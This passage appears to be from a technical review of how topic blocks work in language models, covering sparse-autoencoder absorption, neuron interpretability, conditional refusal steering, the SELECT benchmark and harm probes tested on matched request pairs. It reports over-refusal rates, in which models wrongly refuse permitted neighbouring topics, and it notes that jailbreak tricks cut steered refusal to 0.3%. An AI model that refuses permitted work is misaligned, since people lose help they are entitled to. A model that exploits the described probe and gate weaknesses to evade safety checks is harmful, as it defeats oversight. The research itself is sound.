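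They then looked for the same pattern in language models, using the first letter of a word as the general concept. Unlike "weapon", "starts with S" either clearly applies to a word or clearly doesn't. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and compared SAE latents with a linear probe trained on the same activations.

One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

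To check that the model was using that contribution, the researchers switched off the "short" latent, which sharply lowered the model's score for the correct letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, switching off the latent had no significant effect.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. No SAE's first-letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. The absorption rate was the share of the probe's correct answers on which the first-letter latents were inactive and a single other latent clearly carried the information. It averaged about 0.35 in the worst SAEs, and it rose with the number of latents and with the pressure towards sparsity. The thresholds used to calculate the rate are somewhat arbitrary, but the researchers think it is probably an underestimate, because it ignores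 cases in which several latents carry the information together or the main latent is only weakly active.

Weak activity may be the more common problem for real topics, which seldom form strict hierarchies. In another artificial test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent had a strength of 1.00 when its feature appeared alone, but 0.67 when both appeared. When the researchers instead varied the general feature's strength, the general latent's strength fell to 0.22 or lower on the special cases. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the special cases in the first of these tests and miss them in the second.

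The evidence from language models concerns spelling, so the rates may not carry over to topics. But the derivation applies wherever one feature never appears without another. In the artificial test, a weaker form of absorption also arose when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time.

Making the SAE smaller can cause the opposite failure, called hedging. Shi and colleagues describe how an SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. A small SAE might combine weapons with military history, while a large one might leave crossbows out of weapons. In SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction in every design but worsened absorption in all except Matryoshka. That design trains nested groups of latents, so the smallest group must reconstruct the activation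 on its own. This imposes a hierarchy on the SAE that the model itself may not use.

Latents may also be made up of smaller parts. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's latents. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own latents for each one. In similar work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An operator who wanted to block physics would have to decide what to do with a latent that is partly about spelling.

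### What the SAE was trained on

The latents also depend on the text used to train the SAE, which may differ from the model's training text. The SAE's training loss is an average over its text, so a feature that seldom appears has little influence on it. In the crossbow example, absorption lowers the loss by about 0.59 for each crossbow text. If the SAE's training text contained no crossbows, absorption would not reduce the loss, and there would probably be no crossbow latent. In tests on artificial data, SAEs also recovered rare features less well than common ones.

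Few studies directly compare training sets. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried various datasets when training an SAE for Llama 3 8B and found that chat conversations gave the most effective latents for chat applications (*Understanding and Steering Llama 3*). This is one company's experience with one model, but it is consistent with the SAE training objective. A school that used an SAE trained on chat logs might find many latents for small talk and only one for all chemical weapons.

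Miller and colleagues cite research in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learned substantially different sets of latents. Two schools could therefore each train an SAE on the same model and text, block the latent labelled "weapons", and end up with different internal boundaries.

A plausible label is weak evidence that a latent reflects something in the model. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers trained SAEs but kept some of their parameters at or near their random starting values. A language model then used written labels to predict when each latent would be active. These predictions scored 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

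### Is the mixing in the model or in the tool?

If an SAE adds divisions of its own, it may be better to study the model's neurons directly. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. Early research found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition became the standard explanation for them.

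Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily imply superposition. Suppose two features have directions at right angles to each other, but each direction is at 45 degrees to the axes of the same two neurons. Because of this angle, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) underrated neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", and looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve the choice when they replaced every other unit's value with its average. Previous work had measured the MLP block's output, which sums the neurons' contributions, instead of individual neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.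 A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's choice almost perfectly. This is strong evidence about verb agreement, which is much narrower than a topic.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit that first introduced superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata calls this a misreading, because no later part of the network used that combination of neurons.

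Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The uses look unrelated if the neuron is examined only at the end of training. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would count these responses as related offshoots, but for an operator who wanted to block only shipwrecks, blocking those topics too would be overblocking.

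In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used a larger Qwen model and set the weakest 92.2% of activations in one class of neurons to zero for each token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, so this is only weak evidence that the descriptions could separate passages on neighbouring topics. The researchers also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

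In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, as if it represented unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output.

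Critics have so far challenged the measurements of sparsity more than the descriptions of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many for a person to inspect.

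The same study examined two "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to only some groups of neurons, and found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means instead. The researchers have not yet repeated the check on the model that Goodfire used or tested the 90% estimate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the results hold for companies' unpublished architectures, though some results probably do.

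Current evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cause at least part of the mixing, since they absorb features that are perfectly separate in the data. Neurons also appear far easier to understand than they did in 2023, when a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. It is less clear how much mixing remains in the model, because that depends on which uses of a neuron count as related.

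### What a clean neuron would settle

If most neurons had one clear meaning, operators could avoid the gaps that SAEs introduce, but they would still have to find neurons that matched their topic. The "John" neuron has a clear meaning, but a school that switched it off to block password cracking would also interfere with answers about the Gospel of John. In Cammarata's image models, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had several. The neurons in both networks would have clear meanings, but an operator who wanted to block a single kind of car would find a neuron for it only in the larger one.

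*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a neuron or latent as the set of inputs that activate it. Under these definitions, a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have chosen to name. A unit that responds to both tigers and cars seems to mix two concepts because people name them separately, but the inputs that activate it form a set as well defined as any other.

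They also prove limits on which concepts such units can pick out in an SAE of the classic design. A single latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, like the linear probe described earlier. Requiring several latents to be active at once gives a region with several flat sides. This region can't have a hole or a dent, because it contains every point on the straight line between any two points inside it. The concept "weapons, except in history lessons" may not fit this shape. If the activations for permitted history questions lie between those for forbidden requests, no such combination can include all the forbidden requests and leave out the history questions, even if each latent has a clear meaning.

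Practical tests also suggest that interpretable units are useful but don't show where an operator wants the boundary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, the examples that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output, without using labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labels give a classifier information about where someone wants the boundary, which a neuron's description lacks.

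## If a model is made to refuse one harmless topic, what else does it refuse?

Conditional steering also relies on labelled examples. It blocks a topic using a gate that detects whether a prompt is on the topic and a refusal vector that makes the model decline if it is. Either part can cause an error.

### How the gate works

To build a gate for harmful requests in general, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a random harmless instruction. For each layer, they averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, centred the two groups on their common mean, and found the direction along which the averages varied most. This direction is the layer's condition vector, c.

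Lee and colleagues used a different comparison to get the refusal vector, v. They took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and followed each with typical openings of both a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and an answer ("Sure! Let me"). The instructions are the same in both sets, so the difference between the sets should contain refusal but no particular topic.

When a new prompt arrives, the method compares its activation h with c, and replaces h with

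h + f(s) × αv.

Here s is the similarity between h and c, and α is again the strength of the steering. The function f(s) is 1 if s falls on the topic's side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In its basic form, the similarity works out as

s = |h·c| / (|h| |c|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, ignoring its sign. (In practice, the researchers also pass part of the calculation through a squashing function.) A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and the side of the threshold that counts as on topic. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when s was below 0.048 at layer 7. The condition vector therefore doesn't have to point towards the topic, as long as it separates the examples.

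Because the gate uses an angle, its internal boundary is a cone around c, and the length of an activation doesn't affect whether it is blocked. In the invented two-number model from earlier, the siege question was at (3, 0), the bomb request at (3, 3) and the long artillery essay at (5, 0). With c = (1, 1), their cosine similarities to c are 0.71, 1 and 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 therefore blocks only the bomb request, whereas the linear probe also blocked the essay.

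Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and few would have been close to the boundary.

Another of their experiments suggests that close topics are harder to separate. They reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything outside a single category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally better for categories whose prompts differed more in meaning from the rest.

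### What happens without a gate

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measures the effects of applying refusal steering to every prompt. The researchers asked a small model, Phi-3 Mini, for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and recorded which SAE latents were active while it refused. They then chose the latent that most increased refusals of harmful prompts in a trial, and fixed it at a high value.

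| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Constant | 96.0% | 68.4% |
| Conditional | 85.9% | 9.1% |

Constant steering made the model refuse more than two-thirds of the safe prompts and lowered its scores on unrelated tests. Conditional steering prevented most of the wrongful refusals but lost about a quarter of the gain on harmful prompts. A gate that flagged prompts at random within each group would produce these figures if it flagged about 5% of the safe prompts and 73% of the harmful ones.

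For that gate, however, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model separate from Phi-3 Mini. This model, trained to classify harmful text, read each prompt and switched the steering on or off. It came from the same developers as the benchmark, so it probably did better on these prompts than it would on unfamiliar ones. The experiment is good evidence that refusal steering needs a gate, but it didn't test whether a model's own activations can provide one.

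The refusal vector seems to contain little information about topics. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B and finds that they mainly correspond to the reason the model gives for refusing. The researchers rewrote prompts to call for a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same. Steering with the resulting direction made the model give the new reason. For example, it replied that an AI cannot perform actions in the real world, including taxidermy.

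A vector built from refusals on one subject may still affect that subject before others. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) built one largely from Chinese political questions that Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger and newer model, already refused. They then applied it to every prompt. The refusal rate on world politics questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with minimal effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they pushed the rate towards 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

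This partial selectivity doesn't necessarily mean the vector represents politics. The model already refused a quarter of the political questions, so it may have been close to refusing many of the others. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a robust version would need carefully chosen training data or a gate.

### A test with harmless topics

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that uses harmless topics to test how blocking one topic affects neighbouring ones. Safety training already makes chatbots refuse many harmful requests, so the effect of a new block is easier to isolate on topics that few models would otherwise refuse to discuss, such as rivers.

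The topics come from YAGO, a public database that records, among other relations, which things are kinds of others. Vasisht and colleagues started with products, people, places, organisations and creative works, and followed these links down up to six levels to build a tree of 394 concepts. If the blocked concept is rivers, its descendants include the Nile, its ancestors include water bodies, and its siblings, which share its parent, include oceans. A perfect block would refuse questions about rivers and the Nile, and answer those about oceans and water bodies in general.

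GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each concept. The researchers used 20 of them to build the block and the other 30 to test it, for a total of 11,820 test questions. They blocked one concept at a time and measured how often the model refused questions about the concept and about its descendants. They also measured specificity, the share of questions about siblings and ancestors that the model still answered. The false-block rate among these neighbours is 100% minus specificity.

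They compared five ways of creating the block:

- an instruction in the prompt
- a longer prompt with six worked examples, which also asks the model to reason before answering
- conditional steering
- fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of refusals and ordinary answers
- fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer over another

The six models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Vasisht and colleagues tested only the two prompting methods on the GPT models, since the other methods need access to a model's internals.

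Their gates used few examples. For each concept, they took 20 related questions (15 about the concept itself and 5 about its descendants) and 20 unrelated ones, 5 of them about its parent and siblings. They set aside 5 from each group to choose layers and thresholds, which left 15 of each, or 225 possible pairs. The condition vector was the main direction of the differences between the paired activations.

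### Steering on Llama 3.1 8B

With conditional steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.6% of questions about the blocked concept, but only 69.0% of questions about its descendants, the special cases that are part of the topic. It also refused 20.8% of questions about siblings and ancestors, which fall outside the topic.

A question about a descendant was only about 3.3 times as likely to be refused as one about a sibling or ancestor. If users asked equal numbers of each kind, about 23% of the refusals would be wrong.

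The false-block rate is also far above the 2% to 6% that Lee and colleagues found on ordinary harmless prompts. The two experiments used different topics and mostly different models, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But one would expect such a gap if errors cluster near the boundary, as they did with the cyberattack probe at Google DeepMind.

Some of the 20.8% may not be overblocking. One of SELECT's sample questions for "people" asks for famous explorers in history. An operator who had blocked "explorers" would want the model to refuse it, but the benchmark would count that refusal as an error because the question is listed under "people", an ancestor of "explorers". Questions about sibling concepts are less likely to have this problem.

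### Prompting and fine-tuning

The other techniques make the same two errors in different proportions. These are the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Technique | Blocked concept | Descendants | Siblings and ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 97.4% | 72.6% | 21.5% |
| Instruction with examples | 97.0% | 83.8% | 31.4% |
| Conditional steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 30.4% |
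| Fine-tuning and DPO | 70.2% | 67.4% | 24.5% |

The plain instruction and conditional steering gave almost the same results, even though one changes the input and the other changes activations. Adding examples to the prompt made the model refuse more questions about descendants, but also more about neighbours. With fine-tuning, the refusal rate fell less from the concept to its descendants, partly because the model refused fewer questions about the concept to begin with.

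Across the four open models, the refusal rate fell from the concept to its descendants by an average of 26 percentage points with steering and 7 with fine-tuning. But fine-tuned models wrongly refused 31% of questions about neighbours, compared with 14% for steered models. Vasisht and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the best trade-off for single concepts because the share of descendant questions refused is closest to the share of neighbour questions answered. The wider gap for steering mostly reflects underblocking, since steered models answer most neighbour questions but refuse few descendant questions, although Vasisht and colleagues take it as a sign of over-refusal. An operator who is more concerned about wrongful refusals than underblocking might well prefer steering.

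The techniques also received different information about where the boundary should be. Half of the forbidden questions used in fine-tuning were about descendants, compared with a quarter of those used for the steering gate. The plain instruction, which came with no examples, was to refuse questions specifically about the concept and answer only questions unrelated to it. This left it unclear whether the model should refuse a question about oceans when the concept was rivers. Some of fine-tuning's advantage on descendants may therefore come from its examples.

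The model mattered at least as much as the technique. With only an instruction, GPT-4o refused 97.9% of questions about the blocked concept, 69.2% of those about its descendants and 4.7% of those about its neighbours. It overblocked much less than Llama but missed about as many special cases. Gemma 2 2B refused only 25.2% of questions about the blocked concept with the plain instruction. With worked examples it refused 99.4%, which would look nearly perfect in a test of the blocked concept alone, but it also refused 76.7% of questions about neighbours.

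### Depth, distance and combined topics

Prompting and steering became less reliable further down the tree from the blocked concept. On Llama, refusal rates with these methods were 20 to 60 percentage points lower for descendants five links away than for those one link away. An operator who used either method to block "places" might find that the model refused questions about cities in general but answered questions about a particular town. Fine-tuned models refused distant descendants about as often as close ones, or more often.

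By contrast, refusal on the blocked concept itself rose by about 7 points on average from the first to the fifth level of the tree, where concepts are narrower. Refusal on descendants also rose, but specificity fell, probably because narrow concepts resemble their neighbours more. For example, questions about rivers and lakes are more alike than questions about people and places. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that categories further from the others in meaning are easier to separate.

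SELECT also has 156 combined concepts, such as consuming alcoholic beverages in parks, or damage to rivers from the production of nylon. The researchers created them by filling 12 templates with concepts from the tree, and arranged them in a tree of their own. Each has 20 test questions. These are the results for Llama:

| Technique | Blocked combination | Descendants | Siblings and ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
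| Instruction only | 92.0% | 77.3% | 36.6% |
| Instruction with examples | 88.7% | 76.2% | 41.3% |
| Conditional steering | 97.6% | 81.8% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 75.4% | 84.6% | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 67.9% | 70.6% | 39.6% |

Steering blocked more descendants than it did with single concepts, but also nearly twice as many neighbours. Its average false-block rate across the four open models rose from 14% to 36%. Fine-tuning went from the best balance to the worst, and fine-tuned models refused an average of 52% of questions about siblings and ancestors.

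A combination is difficult to block because the model should refuse only when both parts are present, and siblings usually share one of them. If the block is on alcohol in parks, a sibling might be about alcohol in some other public place. A method that responds strongly to either part will refuse these questions too, just as the linear probe blocked the artillery essay. Operators' rules are often combinations of this kind, such as "weapons, but only how to make them".

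The way Vasisht and colleagues detected refusals may have exaggerated this problem. They searched each response for phrases that usually signal a refusal, including "illegal", "not allowed" and "not permitted". A helpful answer about drinking in parks or dumping chemicals in rivers could easily contain one of these phrases. They would then have counted it as a refusal, unless the rest of the response met their test for a reversed refusal. Answers about single concepts like rivers or novels should cause fewer such mistakes.

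### Do these errors reveal the model's own boundary?

The refusal rates measure the whole system, so they don't show that Llama represents rivers and oceans too close together, or the Nile too far from rivers. The errors have several other possible explanations.

Weak steering is one. If the model rarely refuses when the gate is closed, its refusal rate is roughly

g × r,

where g is the share of questions that open the gate and r is the share the model refuses once it is open. Llama refused 97.6% of questions about the blocked concept, so both g and r must have been at least 97.6% there. If r was the same for descendants, then g must have fallen to about 70% to give a refusal rate of 69.0%. The refusal vector probably did work about equally well on descendants, since the researchers had tuned it until the model refused more than 90% of a set of assorted harmless questions. Most of Llama's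 misses therefore probably came from the gate.

The same reasoning doesn't work for Gemma 2 9B, which refused only 79.7% of questions about the blocked concept. For each of the others, either the gate stayed closed or the vector failed to produce a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusal steering had a strong effect on a Llama model, a moderate one on Qwen and a smaller one on Gemma. Weak steering is therefore a plausible cause of some of Gemma's misses.

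A single refusal vector may also work poorly on harmless topics. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but even five directions together did not reliably cover the variation in refusals in general contexts. Vasisht and colleagues derived their vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, so it may work less consistently on a question about novels than on a request for a bomb.

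Missing knowledge is another possible explanation. A model that doesn't know something is a river can't be expected to refuse questions about it. Vasisht and colleagues checked this by asking each model whether the narrower concept was an instance, subtype or category of the broader one. For most models and techniques, the model got this relation wrong for only about 35% of the missed questions, so ignorance can explain at most about a third of the failures. It perhaps explains fewer, or none if the models were wrong just as often about the relations behind their successful refusals. In the remaining failures, the model could classify the concept correctly when asked, as Llama could with dolphins.

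Even when the gate is at fault, it shows only one of the boundaries the activations allow. Fifteen related and fifteen unrelated questions determined each condition vector, and different questions would have given a different vector. A probe trained on more data might separate the Nile from the Atlantic using the same activations.

Different techniques mostly failed on different concepts. If the errors mainly reflected how models organise concepts, the techniques should have failed on the same ones. When Vasisht and colleagues ranked concepts by how well each technique blocked them, the correlations between most pairs of techniques were below 0.5. The exceptions were similar techniques, with 0.67 for the two kinds of prompting and 0.61 for the two kinds of fine-tuning. Rankings from different models with the same technique were more alike. For example, the correlation between Llama and Gemma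 2 9B was 0.81 when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that the errors depend heavily on the technique, though models could still share an arrangement of concepts that affects each technique differently. How often a concept appeared in a large collection of training text also had little relation to how well most blocks worked.

A missed refusal is even harder to interpret when the wording of the prompt changes. Vasisht and colleagues tried ten known tricks for getting around refusals on 30 concepts, and the worst-case refusal rate for steering on Llama dropped from about 95% to 0.3%. The topics stayed the same, so the gate was sensitive to wording, the refusal vector was weak against the tricks, or both.

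The program used to detect refusals also makes errors. On 934 hand-labelled responses, it counted 8.8% of answers as refusals and missed 3.6% of real refusals. If these error rates held for Llama's responses to questions about neighbours, the true false-block rate would be about 14% instead of 20.8%. But the same correction raises the 97.6% refusal rate on the blocked concept to an impossible 101%, so the error rates can't hold for every group of responses. The correction hardly changes the descendants' rate, so the underblocking is more certain than the exact amount of overblocking.

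### Later tests

SELECT's models are now old, and most of them are small. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) tested conditional steering on the newer Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B with seven harmless concepts: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. They wanted to stop the model from mentioning a concept, not to make it refuse. They steered away from the concept's average activation and towards the average for the other six. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the output still referred to the concept.

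They also limited the damage steering could do. The model's error in predicting Wikipedia text could rise by no more than 5%, and the probability it gave to correct answers on a general knowledge test could fall by no more than 3%. Within those limits, Lee and colleagues' method left references to the concept at about 65% of their original level in Gemma and 67% in Qwen. Fereidouni and colleagues changed only the numbers in the activation that seemed to be expressing the concept at that moment. Their full method lowered the figures to 49% in Gemma and 61% in Qwen.

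Much of each concept therefore remained, even though the researchers chose the best steering strength within the limits for each concept. Stronger steering might have removed more, but with more damage to the model's other abilities. The gate is not the only limiting factor in this setting, because a model can start writing about football after a prompt that doesn't mention it.

The experiment doesn't measure what happened to neighbouring topics such as rugby or toddlers. Wikipedia text and general knowledge questions cover so many subjects that damage to one neighbour would barely affect the average. The judge also used a dictionary definition for each concept, which defined "church" as a group of Christians with their own beliefs. Under that definition, a text about church architecture would be a very close but permitted neighbour.

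*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports more encouraging results from steering models that read both images and text so that they refuse questions outside a chosen subject. The steered models kept a high refusal rate on those questions and wrongly refused few within the subject. Giving the models a persona in the prompt led to many more wrongful refusals in some subjects. A boundary between whole subjects is probably easier to draw than one between rivers and oceans, which may explain part of the difference from SELECT.

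## Can a probe tell a forbidden request from a permitted one on the same topic?

The steering gates in SELECT were built from about 30 questions each, so a shortage of examples may explain some of their errors. Researchers have many more labelled examples of harmful requests, and most work on probes uses them. Probes seem almost perfect on the usual datasets of harmful and harmless requests. They do much worse on matched pairs, where a harmful request and a permitted one share a topic, unless their training data include similar pairs.

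### From broad examples to matched pairs

Schwarz measured this drop on the 450 matched pairs mentioned earlier. For each of five models, Schwarz built a probe from 100 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and 100 in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. To represent each request, Schwarz took the highest value of each number in the activation across the request's tokens. The probe's direction was the average for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones. Schwarz used another 100 requests of each kind to choose the layer and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 95% of these harmful requests.

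Schwarz then applied the probes, with their thresholds unchanged, to two kinds of test. The broad test combined 320 other AdvBench requests with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. These harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" The main matched test had 70 pairs, which a language model drafted and Schwarz reviewed by hand. Each pair contains a request for help with a harmful action and a request for legitimate work, such as moderation, research or authorised defence, on the same material.

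| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs in the right order (of 70) | Harmful requests blocked (of 70) | Permitted requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
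| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The other 380 pairs gave similar results. Across all 450 pairs, the Llama probe blocked every harmful request and 447 of the permitted ones. The probe for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the five, blocked 400 harmful requests and 237 permitted ones. An operator who tested either probe only on AdvBench and XSTest would have expected almost no wrongful blocks.

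The invented model from earlier, with one number for weapons and one for practical instructions, shows how this can happen. The bomb request is at (3, 3), and many ordinary requests for instructions, such as for a recipe, are at (0, 3). The difference is (3, 0), so a probe built from these examples scores only the topic. It gives the question about gunpowder and sieges, at (3, 0), the same score as the bomb request. XSTest wouldn't reveal the problem, because a question about stopping a computer process is on a different topic from killing people.

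Real probes are less extreme, since they usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the other. Request length may also have contributed to the false blocks. Requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words, many more than the Python question, and the maximum score across a request's tokens tends to be higher when there are more tokens.

### Good ranking without a usable threshold

The Llama probe ordered 58 of 70 pairs correctly, but no single threshold separated the harmful requests from the permitted ones. As in the earlier example of two pairs, the base score differs from pair to pair. Suppose everything the two requests in pair i share, such as topic and vocabulary, contributes a base score bᵢ. The permitted request then scores bᵢ and the harmful one bᵢ + d, each plus some noise. Comparing the two scores cancels bᵢ, but bᵢ still affects whether each score exceeds a fixed threshold.

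If the base scores and the noise are both bell-shaped, with variances B and N, then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(d / √(2N))

AUROC = Φ(d / √(2(N + B))).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The two measures are equal if B is zero, and AUROC falls further below the other measure as the pairs' base scores spread out. Llama's results imply that B is a little over twice N. About 70% of the variation among harmful requests' scores would then come from what each request shares with its permitted partner. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the figure would be about 46%.

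The same model predicts that the best threshold would have an error of 35% for Llama and 22% for Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with 50% for guessing. Error here is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of permitted requests blocked. Schwarz measured 33% and 23% by choosing a new threshold on four-fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. Moving the threshold therefore helps, but most of the error comes from overlap between the scores of harmful and permitted requests.

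Other classifiers didn't solve the problem either. Schwarz fitted three to the same 200 examples: logistic regression, which is also linear, and two methods that can draw curved boundaries. At their own thresholds, they blocked at most 21% of the permitted requests in the main set, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The AdvBench and Alpaca examples are so far apart that many boundaries separate them, so they don't determine where the boundary should run between two requests about the same malicious program.

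A probe with a curved boundary can work better than a linear one when there is enough data to train it. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) used 86,800 labelled prompts to train probes that also multiply activation values together. For some categories of harm and some models, these probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones.

Before the main test, Schwarz set criteria for calling a result an "entanglement wall". They required a large drop in AUROC, better-than-chance ordering of pairs, and substantial errors even with a new threshold. Three of the five probes met all of them, while the results for the two Qwen models were mixed.

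### Is the distinction missing from the model?

A probe could fail on matched pairs because the model doesn't represent the difference, or because the probe's training data didn't require it to use that difference. To find out which, Schwarz trained new probes on the pairs themselves for three of the models. With 56 of the 70 pairs used for training and the rest for testing, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Probes trained on these pairs also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. These three models therefore do represent the difference, though the earlier probes, trained on 200 broad examples, had missed it.

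However, the boundary may partly reflect vocabulary. A classifier that used only word counts, with more weight on rare words, reached an AUROC of 0.955 and an average error of 12% when trained on the same pairs. The two requests in a pair share a topic, but the permitted ones may mention moderation, analysis or authorisation more often. They may also differ in form, since an automatic judge, GPT-5.6, classified the two requests as having the same form in only 72% of its readings. A probe trained on such pairs may have learned to recognise the language of legitimate work, which someone with bad intentions could copy.

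Other results suggest that the activations contain more than vocabulary. When Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, their AUROC on the pairs was between 0.535 and 0.567, little better than guessing. Activation probes trained on the same examples scored between 0.701 and 0.860, so the activations contained information beyond the wording that was still useful on the pairs.

Schwarz got much further without any matched pairs by using a larger collection and a better way of finding the direction. The collection had about 3,000 training requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The direction was

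w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Σ describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which requests of the same kind already differ widely, which may include their topic. AUROC on the main pairs rose to between 0.945 and 0.974.

With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, this method and a close relative caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the permitted ones. On the other pairs, they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests but blocked fewer of the permitted ones, 5% to 14%. Schwarz also changed the prompt format and how tokens were combined, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger collection.

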